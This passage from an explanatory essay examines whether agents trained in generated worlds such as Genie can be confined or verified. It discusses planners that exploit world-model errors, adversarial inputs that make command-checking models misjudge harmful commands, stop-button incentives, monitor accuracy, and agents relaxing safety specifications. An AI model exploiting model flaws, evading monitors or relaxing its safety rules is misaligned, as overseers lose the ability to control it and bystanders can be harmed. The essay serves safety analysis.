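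The game training didn't erase the knowledge SIMA 2 got from Gemini. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on mathematics and 19.5% lower on science. So if somebody prompts Genie for a forest, the agent there still has rough knowledge of what a data centre is and what a power cable does.

SIMA 2 can also train itself. In one experiment, a Gemini model proposed tasks, and a Gemini-based judge scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on the scored attempts. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that SIMA 2 has also improved itself in newly created Genie worlds. That set-up uses pretrained models for the task-setter, judge, agent and world, and the prompt for the world does not restrict the first three.

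None of this shows that SIMA 2 is dangerous. Knowing about the world is very different from being able to act in it. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the test tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. But if SIMA 2 is safe, the reason can't be that it knows only what is in the generated world.

### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

Under certain conditions, developers can't avoid this by building a capable agent that isn't pretrained and has no world model of its own. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under these conditions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned a model of that environment.

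The environment must have a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe, and rules that stay the same over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and must always have at least two possible actions.

For every goal of up to n steps, where n is greater than 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences.

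Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a robot might have to aim for a sticking door to open either at most six times in ten pushes or at least seven. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If the experimenter varies the cutoff, the point where the robot switches goals shows roughly how often the door opens.

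With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5 and at most about 0.0047 for an event with probability 0.001. The second limit is nearly five times the event's probability, so an agent can meet the conditions without learning much about rare events, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent violated the theorem's condition by failing completely at some goals.

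The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses its model to plan. It doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. It also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. For those, Richens and colleagues prove that behaviour can reveal nothing about the probabilities.

The theorem's main limit for confinement is that it applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent, so it is compatible with confining narrow agents. An agent that can achieve many goals in a grid game must have learned how the grid works, but it needn't know anything about the people operating it. Likewise, a chess engine's play reflects the rules of chess, which were already in the supplied model.

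An agent that can achieve varied, long-term goals in the real world probably knows a lot about that world, whatever model its designers supply. This counts against confining the agent through its model. The argument extrapolates from the theorem, because the real world is neither fully observable nor simple enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

Genie worlds don't meet the theorem's conditions either, since the agent sees only part of the world and what happens next can depend on earlier frames. SIMA 2 also might not be competent enough. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*, it struggles with tasks that have many steps, and its memory is limited. Whether or not the theorem applies, the reason to think SIMA 2 isn't confined is its pretraining.

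Richens and colleagues hope the result will help with safety, because developers could extract an agent's world model and examine it. If this worked at scale, developers could directly test what an agent has learned beyond its supplied model. But the tested environment had only twenty states, far fewer than a warehouse would have.

### A missing person and an invented one

Losing confinement might be acceptable if generated worlds include dangers that people forget to write down, for example when a robot has to plan a delivery across a space described as "an empty warehouse".

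A hand-written model might include the aisles and shelves but no people. The planner then chooses the fastest route, which takes the robot around a blind corner at full speed. If a cleaner is working behind that corner, the robot may hit them, and a proof based on the model won't cover this danger, as with the person behind the door in the PDDL room.

In a generated warehouse, a person may appear in some rollouts even though the prompt says "empty", which could also mean that the shelves are bare. The planner then has a reason to slow down at a corner. The robot loses a few seconds if the real warehouse has nobody in it, but slowing down may prevent an accident if a cleaner is there. In this case, wrongly adding a person is clearly a better mistake than leaving one out.

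Extra dangers in a generated world work a little like deliberate overapproximation in a formal model, but a verifier has to consider every possibility the model's author allows, while a generated person appears only by chance. A generated world can therefore also leave dangers out. If a person appears in 2% of rollouts and the planner tests its plans on 50 of them, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that no person appears in any of the 50.

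Invented content can do harm too. If the world model generates a person who opens a gate whenever the robot approaches, the planner may choose the route through the gate, and the real robot will find it shut with nobody there to open it. An invented gap between two shelves would cause the same kind of failure.

A planner that looks for the highest score will tend to find any help invented by the world model, and its plan will then depend on something that doesn't exist. Invented dangers usually make a plan more cautious.

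A real robot also has sensors, which may detect the cleaner whatever the model predicted. But *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* points out that sensors can drift or have their view blocked, so the robot always acts on an estimate. In a hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues, a robot's learned model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. The planner selects that path, and a delay in carrying out the plan leaves too little time to stop.

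### Planners that exploit model errors

Searching for good plans is also an effective way to find a model's mistakes. Suppose a world model wrongly lets the robot drive through a shelf in one of every 10,000 possible plans. A tester who tries 300 random plans has a 97% chance of missing the error. A planner that compares 100,000 plans will encounter it about ten times, and will probably choose one of those plans because driving through the shelf saves time.

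Small errors have a similar effect. Suppose every route takes 60 seconds, but the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five seconds. On average, the route that looks fastest out of ten will seem almost eight seconds faster than it is, and the one that looks fastest out of 1,000 will seem about 16 seconds faster. Searching more routes therefore lowers the predicted time of the chosen route without making it any faster.

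In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned imitation of a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs. In some runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from shooting but didn't work in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random reduced the problem.

Wang and colleagues still describe it as a basic difficulty in October 2026. Errors can build up over a series of predictions, and optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. They conclude that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe. One defence in their survey is MOPO, a method that subtracts a penalty where the learned model is uncertain:

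score = predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is. This caution helps only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong, and learned models often assign low uncertainty to wrong predictions.

As another partial defence, Holtman's design stops the agent if its expected score exceeds a limit. That could catch a model error that makes the agent expect a billion paperclips, but not one that makes it expect to save six seconds by driving through a shelf.

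Current world models have many errors that a planner can exploit, such as walls and objects that don't always block the way. Hand-written models have exploitable errors too. If an author forgets to specify that a door must be open before the robot can pass, the planner will send the robot into the closed door every time. But that mistake is a missing line in a file, so someone can find and fix it.

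### Harmful commands that looked safe

Some software agents already use world models to check their actions. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that type commands on a computer. Before running a command, such an agent can use a text-based world model to predict the result, and run the command only if the prediction looks harmless.

In their opening example, a command is supposed to delete leftover files from a software project. The world model assumes the computer has a setting that stores the project folder's location, because automated build systems commonly have one. The agent's real computer has no such setting, so the command deletes system programs instead. As with the invented person at the gate, the model fills in a typical detail that makes a bad plan look safe.

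The researchers built a benchmark of scripts and tested two models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Code World Model. In some categories, attackers could cause wrong predictions up to 95% of the time. The benchmark is designed to expose weaknesses, so this isn't the error rate in ordinary use, and a wrong prediction does harm only if the agent acts on it. Still, earlier studies had mostly measured average performance, which can be good even if an attacker can reliably make the model fail.

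Imgrund and colleagues regard some causes of failure as fundamental:

- No model can predict how long every possible program will run, and for some programs the only way to find out is to run them.
- Some programs have results that depend on chance or timing, but the world model may predict a single outcome.
- The real computer may have settings or software updates that the model doesn't know about.

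Chance and missing knowledge matter just as much for a robot. A delivery may arrive while the robot is crossing the loading bay, and staff may have moved a shelf since somebody took the photograph. The study tested only text, though, so its results don't provide an error rate for video models.

Adding a world model can also create new risks for the agent. For example, the model may keep the full session history, including a password that someone has since deleted from the computer. The researchers recommend countermeasures but don't claim these can fully protect the system.

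### Which guarantees survive

The table assumes that the designers keep everything else the same and replace a hand-written model with a prompt.

| Guarantee | What it rests on | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never chooses a plan for its effect on the operators | Nothing in the model represents them | Fails |
| The agent has no direct incentive to protect itself from the stop button | The author left out the link between the button and stopping | Fails, unless something other than the prompt removes the link |
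| No plan of any length breaks a safety rule in the model | A checker searches every reachable state | Fails |
| Collisions in the model are rare | Probabilities that the author wrote down | Weakens to an estimate from sampled rollouts |
| The robot cannot go faster than walking pace | A limiter in its motor | Unchanged |
| The agent cannot send anything over the internet | Its computer has no network connection | Unchanged |

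The guarantees that fail all depend on knowing everything the model contains. Good test results can't restore these guarantees, because each one is a claim about every possible plan.

The collision rate has to be estimated from plans the planner selects, because random plans would underestimate it. If n independent rollouts of those selected plans produce no collisions, 3/n is still a valid 95% upper limit on the collision rate. But that limit applies to the generated warehouse, and applying it to the real one requires showing that the two are similar enough.

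Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. Stanford Law School's response, *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026), adds the validity of the learned environment to a framework for AI oversight as a separate item to examine.

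Sampled rollouts can still contribute to a safety case. The University of York describes safety assurance as building justified confidence through evidence, analysis, testing and monitoring over a system's whole life. A few thousand rollouts without a failure could be part of that evidence, alongside trials with the real robot.

The speed limiter and the missing network connection work the same way whatever the agent plans. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* similarly argues that the risk from a robot depends on the model's role, the surroundings, the robot's autonomy and the safeguards around it. A robot with a flawed world model can be acceptably safe behind a fence but might be dangerous in a hospital corridor.

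Limits on an agent's actions also work without the prompt, but how much they protect depends on what the actions control. SIMA 2 can use 96 keys and a mouse. In a Genie world, these do little more than move a character around, but on an ordinary office computer they would let the agent do almost anything a person can do there.

Google DeepMind promotes Genie 3 as a way to train autonomous vehicles "in a completely safe setting". The training is safe because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, but that doesn't make the vehicle safe on a real road. There it needs brakes and sensors that work even when the training was wrong, and these safeguards have to be independent of the world model. If engineers use a generated road with too much grip to decide how early the car should brake, it will brake too late on a real one.

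## Ways to get a checkable model from a text description

A pretrained model can turn a text description into something that people and verifiers can examine, so a designer who wants provable guarantees doesn't have to write the formal model by hand. The result can be a planning file, a program, a 3D scene, or a small abstract model with a measured error.

| Result | What people can inspect | What a verifier can prove | Where pretraining enters |
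|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL file or temporal logic | Every object, rule and starting fact | Claims about every plan the file allows | The translation |
| Program that holds the state | The rules and the current state | Claims about every run if the program is small, otherwise only about the runs somebody tested | The writing of the program, and the pictures if a video model draws them |
| 3D scene | Objects, shapes and positions | Claims about geometry, such as whether a robot fits through an aisle | The choice of objects and where they stand |
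| Learned model with a formal abstraction | The abstract states and their probabilities | Limits on the chance of failure, loosened by the abstraction's error | The learned model, and any language model that writes specifications |

### Translating text into PDDL

*Planetarium* (2024), an early benchmark for translating text into PDDL, pairs 145,918 PDDL problems with text descriptions. Two correct files can use different names for the same block, so the benchmark turns each file into a graph of objects and facts and checks whether the graphs match, which it can do efficiently for three simple domains, such as stacking blocks. *Planetarium* reports that the task was very challenging for the language models of the time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, still calls specification the bottleneck, because on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2%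 of translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

Newer models do much better on the simple domains. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave each model a text description and a finished domain file, and asked for the matching problem file. A file was accepted if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a valid plan and passed review by a second language model. The model had up to three attempts. The results below come from about 60 problems per row, with no worked example in the prompt. PDDL 2.1 adds numbers and durations to PDDL.

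| Model | Problems | Accepted | Same meaning as the reference file | Same structure as the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Planetarium | 50.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Planetarium | 100% | 93.2% | 81.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Planetarium | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PDDL 2.1 | 50.0% | not measured | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | PDDL 2.1 | 98.3% | not measured | 6.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | PDDL 2.1 | 93.3% | not measured | 25.0% |

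The structural test allows different object names but otherwise requires the same objects, starting facts, goals and quantity to optimise. It rejects some correct files, as the Opus 4.7 results on Planetarium show, so some of GPT-5.5's files outside the 6.7% that passed may also be correct. But some mismatches were real mistakes, including missing starting numbers and instructions about what to minimise. If the text asks for the delivery that uses the least fuel and the file leaves out fuel, a planner will still return a valid plan, but that plan may waste fuel.

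The critic is meant to catch such mistakes, but it isn't reliable. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 files by hand, the critic's verdict matched theirs on 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted didn't match the text.

Even the perfect score is limited evidence. Sixty correct files out of 60 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, and Planetarium has been public since 2024, so the models may have seen it in training. The descriptions were also fairly formal, though informal wording may be manageable, at least for short texts. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. Each model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from things the domain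 file couldn't express.

### An unstated precondition

Neither study asked the models to write the rules for actions, which is where a translator can do the most damage. Suppose the text reads "The robot can open the door when it is in the doorway", and the language model writes:

```
(:action open-door :parameters (?d - door)
  :precondition (and (robot-at doorway) (unlocked ?d))
  :effect (open ?d))
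```

The text doesn't mention a lock, but the translator has added one, perhaps because many doors have locks. If the initial state doesn't list the door as unlocked, the closed-world assumption makes it locked, and no action can unlock it. A model checker will then prove that the box never stands in the doorway while the door is open. The proof is correct for this file, but in the room the text describes, the robot can open the door and break the rule.

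The file parses, and a planner can still push the box to the doorway, so neither check reveals the problem. A reader can find it by looking for every condition in the file that has no counterpart in the text. Here that condition is "unlocked", and deleting that one word fixes the rule permanently.

Omissions are harder to spot. If the text says the door opens by itself when the box bumps into it and the translator leaves this out, every line in the file still looks right. To find the omission, the reader has to check that each sentence of the text is represented in the file.

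Once someone has corrected the file, the confinement argument holds again. The planner searches only the file, which people can read. Pretraining influences the model only before planning starts, and the model stays fixed after that.

### Translating text into temporal logic

Temporal logic describes what must hold over time. In linear temporal logic, G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the safety rule for the room is

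G ¬(box in doorway ∧ door open)

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked language models to translate written plans into this kind of logic and to describe each plan's states and transitions in the input language of NuSMV, a standard model checker. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached its goal.

With GPT-5, the checker's verdicts were right 95.9% of the time, not counting the 6.9% of cases that produced no verdict. With the older GPT-4o, 34.6% of cases produced no verdict, and only 52.1% of the rest were right. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 whether each plan was valid, without any formal model, it was right 99.6% of the time. Translation made the answers slightly worse on this test, but it lets somebody examine the formal model behind an answer.

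That examination is necessary because GPT-5's formal models usually had correct syntax but sometimes passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan. Such errors may not lower the accuracy figure, since a wrong model can still produce the right verdict. Ramani and colleagues leave checking the models' meaning to future work.

*PAT-Agent* (2025) adds a repair step, in which a language model revises its formal model after the checker reports a problem. The paper reports that all 40 test tasks passed verification, and it describes the resulting models as correct in meaning too. But a repaired model can pass the check without matching the text. If the checker reports that the box can end up in an open doorway, the language model might remove the error by adding a lock to the door, even if the text mentions no lock. Somebody therefore needs to compare the final version with the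 text as well.

### Worlds written as code

PDDL is a poor fit for a box that slides, tips or bounces. A language model can instead write an ordinary program that stores the state of the world and updates it after each action. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), such programs are deterministic, so their runs can be repeated exactly and the programs can be formally verified. The survey's example is a 2025 system by Lehrach and colleagues that turns the written rules of a game into a Python program, which a planner can then use to search for good moves.

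A program doesn't have to look crude. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes and tests software) builds the world in a simulator or game engine, and a video model draws it. At each step,

next state = f(state, action)

picture = R(visible geometry, earlier pictures, reference image, text)

The function f is the program and R is the video model. The program never takes a picture as input, so a drawing error can't change the state. If the video model draws the shut door as open, the door stays shut in the program. The state can also include a cat in the corridor before anyone opens the door, and a tester can look up where the cat is.

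The coding agent can start from text or from one image. With an image, other models first estimate depth and outline the objects, and the agent uses the results to place the objects in the scene. It then sets their physical properties, writes the rules, tests for problems such as unsupported objects, and makes repairs. In one example it turned a picture of a living room into several connected rooms, most of which the picture didn't show. Language-model pretraining therefore fills in rooms that the input leaves out, and the agent must also choose values such as the floor's friction. These choices are written in the program, so an engineer can find the friction value and change it.

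The video model adds more unstated content. The program sends it only depth or surface directions, so colours and materials come from the reference image, the text and earlier pictures. The model could also draw a worker who doesn't exist in the program. An agent that sees only the pictures might swerve around this worker, but a planner that searches the program would never consider them. A proof that covers every sequence of actions would hold in both cases, because it doesn't depend on why the agent chose its actions.

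Such a proof is realistic for a board game or a small grid. A physics engine that tracks the exact positions of fifty boxes has far too many states for a checker to search, so developers mostly have to test it by running it. They can at least repeat a failed run exactly and look up which rule caused the failure.

*AgentGarten* reports that pretrained agents learned hide-and-seek strategies, such as building shelters, in four rounds of play, compared with millions for conventional reinforcement learning. They probably learned so quickly in large part because they already knew what a ramp or a shelter is. This result doesn't measure how well the generated program matches its description.

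In *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (2026), a language model expands the user's idea into rules and a blueprint, which coding agents then implement. The user may have stated few of those rules, but can read them before the agents start. *Mallea* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2026) lets users change a running world by typing, while the program preserves whatever the request doesn't affect.

*Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) leaves more to the video model. (A different system with the same name predicts the results of computer commands.) The program specifies positions, overall movements and the camera path, and the video model adds fine motion and physical interactions based on its training. A box might tip over in the video while the program records only that it moved.

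Chen and his co-authors' coding agent can also rewrite the world's rules while it runs. If a player kills a city's ruler, for example, the agent can work out who takes power and write code for the consequences. This makes the world more flexible, but a proof about the old program may not hold for the new one. A verifier would therefore have to check each revision before it takes effect. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

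### Explicit 3D scenes

A designer may only need to know what is in the world and where. Systems such as Meta's WorldGen and World Labs' Marble build a 3D scene for this purpose. According to Liu and colleagues, WorldGen takes a text prompt, divides the scene into separate objects and produces a world that users can walk through.

A complete list of objects settles many of the questions that a prompt leaves open. If it lists only one box, the scene has no second box behind the camera. If it includes an unwanted cat, the designer can delete it, which works far better than writing "no cat" in a prompt. The software can also measure the scene to check, for example, that a robot 60 cm wide fits through the narrowest aisle, which is 80 cm wide.

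The list is only as good as the division into objects. Some systems, such as WonderWorld, represent a scene as many small coloured blobs. A designer can inspect and move the blobs, but another program has to decide which ones make up the box, and it can make mistakes. A door may also be just a door-shaped part of the wall, with nothing behind it.

Even a perfect inventory of a scene's objects doesn't determine how they behave, such as whether the box slides or tips when the robot pushes it, or whether the door opens. Liu and colleagues count WorldGen among the early methods whose worlds are static, with no moving objects to interact with. To add behaviour, somebody has to load the scene into a physics engine and supply weights, friction values and hinges. If a language model supplies them, its pretraining influences the rules as well as the objects, and an engineer has to check those details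 too.

### Abstractions with a measured error

Some tasks need a learned model because nobody can write down all the rules, such as those for how workers move around a warehouse. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes pairing such a model with a simpler one that a verifier can analyse. The simpler model groups many detailed situations into a few abstract states. For example, one state could be "robot in the main corridor, nobody within two metres", regardless of the lighting or the colour of the boxes.

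Abstraction error measures how far the simpler model's predictions differ from what actually happens. One simple version, for a situation s and an action a, is

error(s, a) = ½ × Σ |actual probability − predicted probability|

where the sum runs over the possible next abstract states. Suppose the abstract model predicts that the robot crosses the corridor safely 99% of the time and collides 1% of the time, but the real figures are 96% and 4%. The error is ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03.

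If the abstract model's error is at most ε in every situation, the actual chance of a collision within n steps differs from the verifier's figure by at most n × ε. Suppose a verifier proves that the abstract robot collides in at most 1% of 20-step trips. With ε = 0.001, the collision rate in the actual environment is at most 1% + 20 × 0.1% = 3%.

It is hard to show that a model is accurate "in every situation", because developers usually measure its average error over the places the agent has visited. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trains mainly in one corridor and then finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data don't include the forklifts there. If the robot spends 1% of its time on the shortcut and the error there is 0.5, the shortcut adds only 0.005 to the average. Once the robot uses the shortcut for every delivery, the old average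 no longer reflects the model's error on the robot's route. The verifier should therefore mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this approach. Delgrange and others have trained world models with a measurable abstraction error and used them to verify learned behaviour. Recent work gives conditions under which an agent can update its behaviour without making it worse. But existing estimates of abstraction error are conservative, and many assume that the data won't change or that the agent has already explored everything.

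The rest is a proposal, and Delgrange published it in a conference track for new ideas. It includes error estimates that update as the agent moves into new areas, and general world models that carry over from task to task. It also includes a loop for unfamiliar situations:

1. A language model proposes a specification for the task.
2. It writes a small probabilistic program that describes the new surroundings.
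3. A model checker compares the program with the specification and reports any counterexamples.
4. The language model revises its work.
5. The agent acts, collects new observations and starts again.

Delgrange acknowledges that the programs may be inconsistent, that verification may be too slow, and that errors can grow if the specification drifts. Drift is a particular safety concern because the language model can revise the specification as well as the program. If a corridor is blocked, the model could plan a detour or relax the rule about keeping away from workers. A designer could prevent it from relaxing the rule by making the safety rules read-only.

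Genie-style worlds would be a difficult case because what happens next can depend on earlier frames as well as the current abstract state. Delgrange's framework needs only a simulation of the environment, but an error measured in a generated warehouse doesn't apply to a real warehouse.

### Checking the world while it runs

A designer can also keep the generated video and have a second model analyze it, as Gemini does for Genie 4. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 vision-language detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in judging robot tasks on the FailBench benchmark. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 0.5.

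If ten of 100 runs are failures, a detector that correctly classifies 77% of the failures and 77% of the successes will miss about two failures and raise about 21 false alarms. This accuracy is good enough to sort videos before a person looks at them, but not to certify that a rule always holds.

The checker's criterion can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction didn't mention or a check that contradicted the instruction. An unmentioned success condition is the same problem as an unstated precondition, but it occurs in the test rather than the model.

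Worlds written as code allow a much better check, because a monitor for the room only has to read two variables, the position of the box and the state of the door. It can also copy the state, try the next action on the copy, and block the action if it breaks the rule. But on a real robot, the monitor has to estimate these values from sensor data, so it is again subject to perception errors.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in language-model agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.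 Each result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the survey's main claims as very weak.

### What checkability costs

A PDDL file gives the strongest guarantees but describes the world in the least detail. The problems in the Planetarium and PDDL 2.1 tests averaged about eight or nine objects, while a warehouse has thousands. A language model could write a much longer file, but the guarantee depends on somebody comparing it with the text, and few people would read ten thousand lines carefully enough to notice an error such as one extra lock. The file also contains no pictures, so it can't be used to train a robot that relies on a camera.

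Code covers more kinds of behaviour, and the simulated world can look realistic if a video model renders it. But developers have to build each environment separately, and nothing happens unless the program includes it. If a robot knocks over a bucket of water in a world without code for liquids, the floor stays dry. A video model might show a puddle because its training videos included spilled water, but the robot wouldn't slip in it.

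Much of the cost of a 3D scene is in making the objects. Chen and colleagues point out that detailed shapes, materials and animations are expensive to produce, and that they fix the look of the world early. That may be acceptable for one warehouse, but it makes training a robot in thousands of different warehouses harder.

A measured abstraction can keep the variety and realism of the learned model, but its guarantee covers only situations with enough data. For example, if the verifier rules out a shortcut until it has that data, a robot must take a longer route, and someone must supervise the trips that test whether the shortcut is safe.
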